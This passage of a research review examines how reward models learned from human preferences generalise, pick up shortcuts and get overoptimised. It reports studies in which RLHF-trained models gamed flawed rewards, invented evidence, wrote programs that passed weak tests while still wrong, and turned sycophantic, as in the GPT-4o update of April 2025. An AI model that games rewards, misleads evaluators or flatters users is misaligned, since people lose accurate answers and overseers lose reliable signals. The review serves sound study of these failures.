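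The researchers mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model learned from half of a dataset and then labelled the other half for the large model. For comparison, the researchers also trained large models directly on the datasets' original labels, and these models are the clearest evidence of how well ordinary reward models transfer. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models, each with eight billion parameters.

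| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.3% on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of about 18 points. The model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores 72.6% on that same test, so about 12 of the 18 points are a transfer gap. The other seven or so reflect a test that is harder or has noisier labels. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain them, since Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3.

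A 12-point gap is large when guessing scores 50%. On the Anthropic Helpful test, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful beats guessing by nearly 23 points and the one trained on HelpSteer3 by 11, so training on HelpSteer3 gives only about half the improvement that training on Anthropic's own labels does. The gap on the HelpSteer3 test is almost the same, at 11.6 points, with the HelpSteer3 model ahead.

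Over all 24 transfers, Le and colleagues found an average gap of 5.2 points for models trained on original labels. Calculated from their accuracy figures, the gap is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. The low harmlessness figure may not mean that people's views on harm carry over better, because it depends on the results for one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained on either of the other two harmlessness datasets predicted its labels better than models trained on it. The Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, against 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. Perhaps the dataset's training pairs are noisier than its test pairs, or models learn something from them that does not help on the test pairs. Without these four transfers, the average gap is about 7.4 points.

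Accuracy fell on new datasets even with the original labels, and replacing those with a small model's labels lowered it by only another 1.2 points on average. With the simplest method, the large model beat its small teacher on 22 of the 24 transfers, by 2.4 points on average, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. These figures point against the paper's title, which suggests that gains from weak-to-strong training disappear on new data.

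In these experiments the small model labelled the kind of data it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had the small model label unfamiliar data instead. On a public set of photographs with 19 kinds of image corruption, the large model trained on those labels was less accurate than the small model on 11 of them. Results for preferences may differ from those for photographs, but evaluators can also be asked to judge things they know little about, as a contractor would be if asked to judge advice on heart medication.

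### Anchoring

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset distorts general knowledge that the language model already had. Their remedy, which they call representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model during training and penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda D$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the preference labels. D is the average squared difference between the two models' internal representations of the responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 after larger values restricted the model too much.

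In the Llama example, a large model trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful without anchoring and 61.2% with it, the latter being as good as training on the original labels. Across all transfers, models without anchoring scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on the target dataset, and anchoring reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Anchoring typically added about 14% to training time.

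Anchoring sometimes lowered scores. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring, while the same model without anchoring and its small teacher both scored 59.4%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. When the Llama model was trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3, anchoring lowered its score from 68.9% to 66.3%.

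The remedy mostly recovers what is lost with weak labels. On average, it does not change the 5.2-point transfer gap, which suggests that distortion of earlier knowledge is at most part of the problem.

### Prompts that say what the user wants

Some new prompts explicitly call for a different standard. A lawyer who asks what armed robbery is might need a terse legal definition, while a youth worker might need an explanation that teenagers will listen to. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such requests. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in different styles and then write a prompt to suit each response. The reward model had to give the highest score to the response that fitted the prompt.

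Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to rank the responses, did best of the 24 reward models. It succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2, a purpose-built reward model with eight billion parameters, did almost as well at 49.16%. The two differed much more in consistency when Zhou and Li reworded the prompts without changing the request. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

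A reward model that ignored the prompt would always pick the same response, so it would be right for exactly one prompt in four. The best models in the test clearly did better, but they still chose the wrong response about half the time. The two implicit models scored only 30% and 31%, while an explicit model from the same family as the higher-scoring one scored 39%.

The researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks, but people otherwise played no part in making the test. The "right" response is the one that a language model wrote the prompt to fit, and real users might often have been happy with a different one. The score therefore doesn't measure how often reward models disagree with people, though it does show that they respond only weakly to differences that the prompts spell out.

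### Predicting the choices of real users

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models more directly, against people's own choices. It compared two models on pairs of answers from Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. One was Arena's own unpublished model, trained on more than five million human preference pairs. The other was the Skywork model that did well in Zhou and Li's test. The researchers left out ties.

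| Subject | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Both models did best on maths, perhaps because people who can check an answer tend to vote for the correct one. On coding, the Skywork model was barely better than guessing, given a margin of error of about seven points. It was wrong about two times in five on everyday requests, where there is the least evidence besides preference labels.

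The comparison does not isolate one cause, because Arena's model had learned from votes on the same website and is also four times as large. Still, the choice between the two models can greatly affect how AI systems are ranked. Li and colleagues used both to rank 18 systems. For everyday requests, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For the other three subjects, where the ranking method also used benchmarks with known answers, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.99.

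### Failed generalisation or a different consensus

Suppose HelpSteer3's raters would prefer a full page of feedback on the bakery plan, and Anthropic's would prefer three sentences. If a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scores the page higher, that is an error by Anthropic's labels, even though the model correctly predicted what its own raters would prefer. If two teams of raters would choose the same response on 80% of pairs, a model that predicted the first team's choices perfectly would still score only 80% against the second team's.

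Tests that move between datasets are hard to interpret mainly because the content and the labelling change together. HelpSteer3's preferred responses are about seven times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, so the content differs a great deal. The labelling differs too, since Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the better of two responses, mostly by their own idea of helpfulness, while HelpSteer3 combines graded judgements from several raters. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and labelling policies all change at once in their tests, and that they cannot say how much each contributes.

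One of their results is weak evidence that the datasets' labels conflict. In a method called SEAM, the large model writes reasons based on general principles and the small model uses them to choose a label. With Qwen models and HelpSteer3 as the source, SEAM scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, 15 points below training on the original labels, but 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, nine points above training on the original labels. The model that had learned HelpSteer3's standard less well was therefore better at predicting Anthropic's. This would happen if the two standards partly contradict each other, but also if training on HelpSteer3 had damaged general knowledge that both datasets require.

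A change of labeller does not always reduce a reward model's accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a small explicit reward model trained on GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback predicted the votes of Arena's visitors 74.4% of the time, matching a model trained on Arena votes. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, however, the same model was right only 58.0% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a model trained on that dataset.

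Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that kept the labelling the same. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same people. In the other, they kept the prompts, took responses from a different language model and had GPT-4 label them by the original procedure. Explicit models still beat implicit ones in both tests, so a difference in labelling policy can't fully explain the gap between them. Nobody has run the same check on the 12-point gap between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful.

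### Separating the two explanations

To check this, a researcher could have both teams label both sets of test pairs. The original raters are probably no longer available, so she would recruit new ones from the same sources, give them the original instructions, and first confirm that they mostly reproduce the old labels. She would then test the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 on all four combinations of rater team and test set, two of which are covered by existing results.

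| Test pairs | Labels from HelpSteer3's team | Labels from Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3's | 79%, nothing new | Only the standard is new |
| Anthropic's | Only the content is new | 61%, both are new |

The most informative cell is at the bottom left, where HelpSteer3's team judges Anthropic's pairs. To find the achievable score there, the researcher would also need that team to label some of Anthropic's training pairs, so that she could train a second model on them. Suppose the second model scores 73%. If the original model scores 72%, it has applied its raters' standard to new content almost perfectly, and it scored only 61% against Anthropic's labels because Anthropic's raters had a different consensus. If it scores 61% here too, it has failed to generalise. A score of 67% would mean that both explanations are partly right.

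The top right cell gives a second estimate of how far the standards differ, on content similar to the model's training data. The researcher could also compare the two teams' labels directly, without any model. If the teams disagreed, she could swap their instructions to see whether the people or the instructions were responsible. The test pairs alone would take about 32,000 judgements if five people from each team labelled every pair. That is a lot of labelling, but similar in scale to the labelling for InstructGPT's reward model.

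The answer would change what a developer should do next. If the reward model had failed to generalise, she could collect labels on the new kind of content or try a method such as anchoring. If the two teams held different standards, better training would only make the model copy one of them more exactly, and she would have to decide whose standard to use. If she thought that agreement makes behaviour correct, she could not use agreement to decide, because the members of each team agree with one another. Someone who treats agreement as evidence could at least ask which team was better placed to judge, for instance by checking how often each one noticed factual errors.

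## Experiments on what reward models learn from preferences

Many standards can fit the same preference labels, so a reward model can predict raters' choices without learning their reasons. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the choices in the training data but isn't a reason for them. If raters like feedback that finds the flaw in a business plan, and such feedback tends to be long, a model can predict their choices well by rewarding length.

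A simple formula shows how differently a model that learned the reason and one that learned the shortcut can treat a new response. Let a response's score be

$$r = aF + bL$$

where F is 1 if the response finds the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and L is 1 if the response is long and 0 if it is short. Suppose that in every training pair one response is long and finds the flaw, while the other does neither. The score gap is then a + b. If raters choose the long response 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model sets a + b to 2, but any split between a and b fits equally well. The split matters once a short response finds the flaw and a long one misses it. The model gives the short response an 88% chance of winning if a = 2 and b = 0, but only 12% if a = 0 and b = 2.

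In real data, some pairs break the correlation between the two features. A model could learn the correct weights from those pairs, but a large model can also memorise them individually and keep using the shortcut everywhere else.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having trained on it. They trained the same kind of reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They kept each user's pairs together, which stopped the model from learning a user's taste from her other choices. The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is

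$$M = \bar{P}_{\text{in}} - \bar{P}_{\text{out}}$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice, averaged over the runs that included the pair (in) or left it out (out). A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.30 has a memorisation of 0.65, which means the model mostly gets it right because it has seen it. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05, because what the model learned from other pairs already covers it.

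The researchers did this for PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and for the English part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000. Models did well on most pairs whether or not they had trained on them, and highly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what kinds of pair the models memorised, the researchers had language models label every response for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal. They then predicted the probabilities from the differences between the two responses and from facts about the users and the data collection. These predictions explained between a third and just under two thirds of the variation.

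The reward models used much of their memory for easy pairs. PRISM's users had scored each response from 1 to 100, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more confident the model became after training on the pair. On unseen pairs, the gap made little difference to its confidence unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal model would use general rules for obvious cases and memory for close ones. Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, which used the size of the gap directly, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the training method did not use it.

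The reward models also relied on cues from how each dataset was made. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and the strongest such cue was which of them had written a response. The reward model never saw the language models' names, but it could detect their styles. It gave higher scores to responses from the language models that users usually preferred, so it did badly on unseen pairs in which a user preferred a response from an unpopular one. This cue doesn't help with responses from language models outside PRISM, so relying on it may contribute to the loss of accuracy on new datasets.

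A single language model wrote all of Community Alignment's responses, so that cue was missing. The reward models still did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as another artefact of data collection, because they found that these users did not differ from the rest in their English or choice of topics. However, the result would look the same if these users had different preferences.

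On unseen pairs, the models tended to overrate longer, more complex responses and ones that did what the user asked. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as refusals that users had preferred. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs often had a very short winning response, sometimes a single word. The models gave middling probabilities to pairs about divisive political topics whether or not they had trained on those pairs, which is reasonable where users disagree.

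These findings are associations, and an experiment that changed one feature at a time might not confirm them all. The estimates for unseen pairs are also noisy, because each pair was left out of only five runs. The researchers deliberately trained the models for three times as long as needed, so ordinary reward models probably memorise less. Their main model had one billion parameters, far fewer than most leading reward models. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, which memorised slightly more, did little better on unseen pairs and depended on much the same features. They do not extend their conclusions to models with more than ten billion parameters.

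Reward models learn some of what developers intend. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise similar features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, while the points added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The trained model still disagreed with 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with many of the same labels, so some of them may be wrong, but the two models may also rely on the same shortcut.

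### Separating a value from a surface feature

Experimenters can create the two-feature problem deliberately. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments and who, by coincidence, all specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned her reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned to favour the specialty might recommend a family doctor who explains nothing.

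In the benchmark, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices one user made between two AI agents. The user always prefers, for example, an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user would choose the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

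Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deeper value in 30% of their predictions and the surface feature in the rest. Every model was below 50%, and more examples did not help. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure only to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The user's past choices fit both rules, so they don't show that the value is the correct answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. When they checked their materials with people, the people picked the option matching a user's value 91% of the time, but they had been told the value, whereas the models had to infer it. People might also have scored low on the models' task. The 33% result is harder to excuse, because the instruction specified which kind of rule to follow. The models did well when the researchers named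 the values, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring the value from a series of choices.

This evidence comes from language models given examples in a prompt, not from reward models trained on thousands of labels. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a perfect match between value and style is a worst case. The result is still relevant because developers usually build reward models from language models, and the reward models may inherit a tendency to rely on surface features.

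### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models usually score whole responses, and there are too many possible responses to check them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this problem by having ten public reward models score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains between about 128,000 and 256,000 words, word fragments and pieces of computer code.

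Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, but also to "homosexuals".

The researchers compared reward models with people using data from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They asked the reward models which single one was the greatest ever and compared the models' rankings with the human ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between a reward model and the human ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the two rankings agree on the order of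 about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. The correlation between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means they agree on about 78% of pairs.

Shortcuts can't explain all of this difference. The website's visitors were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, "Which do you rank higher?" They also weren't the people whose labels were used to train the reward models. One-word answers are unlike most of what raters compare, so the study mainly shows what reward models do far from their training data.

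Some of the differences look like shortcuts. People ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that in data about avoiding harm, such groups appear mostly in responses that raters rejected. The raters would have been rejecting the hostility in those responses, but a reward model could learn to give the group's name a lower score. The researchers did not trace this in the training data. They also found that many of the models scored common words higher, even after allowing for how positive the words were. This tendency may come from the underlying language model and not from any rater.

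### When length or style is a reason

A reward model that favours long or well-organised answers may accurately reflect what its raters want, since extra length can add useful detail and a list is easier to scan than a paragraph. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a public training set. When only one response in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The responses with lists may also have been better in other ways, so this figure doesn't settle whether raters wanted the lists themselves.

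The researchers therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that the model had rewritten both versions in the pair. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

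The reward models strongly preferred structured responses, and people seem to want structure too, since the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The average disagreement rate across all models and features was 39.4%. Some of that is probably noise, since people may hardly care which of two near-identical responses wins, and a majority vote of three people can then go either way. Noise is a poor explanation for the rates above 50%, because random votes would produce disagreement only about half the time.

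An experimenter can hold correctness fixed when questions have known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a wrong and a correct answer to each of a set of school maths problems, both about 180 words long, and had a language model pad the correct answer to about 480 words. Their standard is that length should make no difference when correctness is the same, so a reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with and without the padding. This standard still allows length to be related to reward in general.

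All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older one scored padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it came with an admission of doubt.

Advice has no answer key, so the test must use people's judgements. A researcher could write four versions of the feedback on the bakery plan: long and short, each with and without the revenue shortfall. Raters' choices among the four would give estimates of a and b for people, and the reward model's scores would give estimates for the model. If people prefer the longer version even when both mention the shortfall, length is one of the reasons for their choice. If the model's b is much larger than theirs,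 the model is also using length as a shortcut. The four versions would also show whether people value length only when the feedback mentions the shortfall.

Raters can use shortcuts too, such as choosing the longer response because it looks thorough. A researcher could test for this by asking some raters to judge quickly and giving others time to check the responses against the plan. If the raters given more time don't prefer longer responses, a model that learned that preference matches the raters' actual consensus but not their idealised consensus.

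### Removing one bias and strengthening another

Even when a feature is clearly a shortcut, removing it can make a reward model's judgments worse. For example, a reward model might give one point per 100 words and one point for sounding certain. A 300-word response full of caveats about a bakery's sales forecast scores 3, and a confident 100-word response scores 2. If the developer removes the points for length, the scores become 0 and 1, so the model now prefers the confident response.

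In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another without improving the result. They trained a small chatbot against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
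|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. With the penalty, accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the correction had worked. It is less clear that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy, because confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the pressure to be brief may have removed useful content directly.

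Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably detect whether the correction has substituted another bias, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. They construct four cases with the same test responses, reward model and correction, but different starting policies. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, substitutes another bias in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to examine what the trained policy writes and measure features other than the corrected one. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to do this.

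A correction can also remove a feature where it helped identify the better response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an earlier correction for length on pairs with a known better response. For one reward model, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the worse response had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% where the better response did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%. Their own method, which alters less than 2% of the model's internal units, avoided this loss but left accuracy at about 49% on pairs where the worse response was more elaborate.

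Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, had more success by correcting several biases together. Their method finds patterns in a reward model's internal representation that are associated with features such as length, confidence and flattery. For each new dataset, it estimates which features affect the scores most and reduces their weight, without needing to know which responses people preferred. Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The largest gain, from 33% to 51%, was on real votes that went against the models' style biases. Guessing would score 50%, so the correction mostly stopped style from misleading the models but did not make them good at predicting these votes.

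The improvement carried over to training. When Liu and colleagues trained one chatbot against the original reward model, its responses grew from 274 to 331 words, but with the corrected model they grew only to 285. Its rated quality was slightly higher with the correction (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). A second chatbot became less wordy with the correction at almost the same quality, and both flattered users less.

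Liu and colleagues examined the trained chatbots, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, but their main comparison does not include stated confidence or factual accuracy, which the length penalty had made worse. They also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge quality. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, three earlier language models chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Sonnet 5 may not share that bias, but people would need to compare the chatbots' responses themselves to show whether they prefer the corrected ones.

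## What happens when systems are trained to win approval

Training a policy against a reward model favours high-scoring responses, including ones unlike any that raters have compared, so a small error in the reward model can cause a large loss in quality. Best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of optimisation, generates n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With four responses to the bakery plan, the winner is probably ordinary feedback of a kind raters have often compared. With 10,000, it may be something the policy would hardly ever write, and raters may never have judged anything like it. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy until such responses become common.

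### A reward model in place of the raters

Measuring such losses with human raters would take a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of people. They called InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy against each smaller model. They could then score the policy's responses with the gold model at every stage.

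At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how soon the smaller model's errors outweigh the gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to 0.8 at d = 4. The researchers chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The gold score rose and fell in a similar way under reinforcement learning.

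Larger reward models and more labels improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A drift penalty like InstructGPT's worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

For the gold score to fall, its relation to the learned score has to change as the policy moves. If the learned score were just the gold score plus well-behaved random error, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing responses whose errors happened to raise their scores, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the relation changes mainly because the responses leave the reward model's training distribution. For instance, a reward model that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it well past the point where it helps.

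The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment can't detect cases where raters are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### How general the curve is

Later work has found that this rise and fall in true reward is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which pattern occurs depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects. Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, shows a similar decline when the policy moves far enough from its starting point, according to the survey *Reward Hacking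 in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model, the gain in true reward can never exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. More labels raise it only slowly. Even if p were 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by about 38%.

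Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences. If it holds for them, a developer can't expect to keep up with a policy's new responses just by buying more labels of the same kind. Collecting new labels as the policy changes helps, but in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

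The decline also appears when researchers measure accuracy instead of a gold score. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a model was tested on 320 examples before and after training. After training, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only four earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Meanwhile, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

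### Persuading people of wrong answers

People who check the policy's responses may miss such a decline. If they share the reward model's weaknesses, a policy that exploits the model may also win their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired ten students with programming experience, who could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged the model's responses from before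 and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | Wrong responses accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on Arena users' votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

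Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics that the passage did not contain. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

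### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good, not for being right. They report that when they reproduced the original training, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

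They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the learned score rose. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original decline.

The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. The second point is a reasonable description of hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question, since a model that can't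 find the right answer can improve its score only by being persuasive.

The replication covers one of the three cases, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. They also found cut inputs in the programming task, but only in about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The original study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it is still good evidence that people can come to approve of more responses even when no more of them are correct.

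That is enough to challenge the constitutive claim. If the students' approval made a program correct, RLHF would have improved the programs by 14 points, yet hardly any more of them worked. This objection doesn't depend on whether the training was realistic, because a single approved program that fails its tests would be enough. Realism matters more to the evidential claim, because a developer who uses approval as evidence needs to know how much less reliable it becomes once a policy has been optimised to obtain it.

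### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that systems trained on people's feedback can learn to mislead them, and say this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. The best-known case involving users' feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

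In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

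Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. Within two days of the full release, it saw that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

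The users' approval conflicted with OpenAI's written standard for its models, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that the standard was right and that it had misread the approval, in effect treating approval as fallible evidence.

This case can't establish what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI released several changes together and calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the problem went away. The accounts also don't give figures for how many users preferred the update or how much more sycophantic it was, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind about it. User feedback contributed to the decision to withdraw the update, but the people who complained may not have been the people who had liked it. One prominent failure also can't show how often such ratings do harm, and OpenAI says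 they are often useful.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can lead training to produce a lot of it. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with the user, and raters choose an agreeing response over a disagreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses then score 0.2 points higher. If training multiplies each response's probability by e to the power of ten times its score, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the policy agrees with the user 88% of the time.

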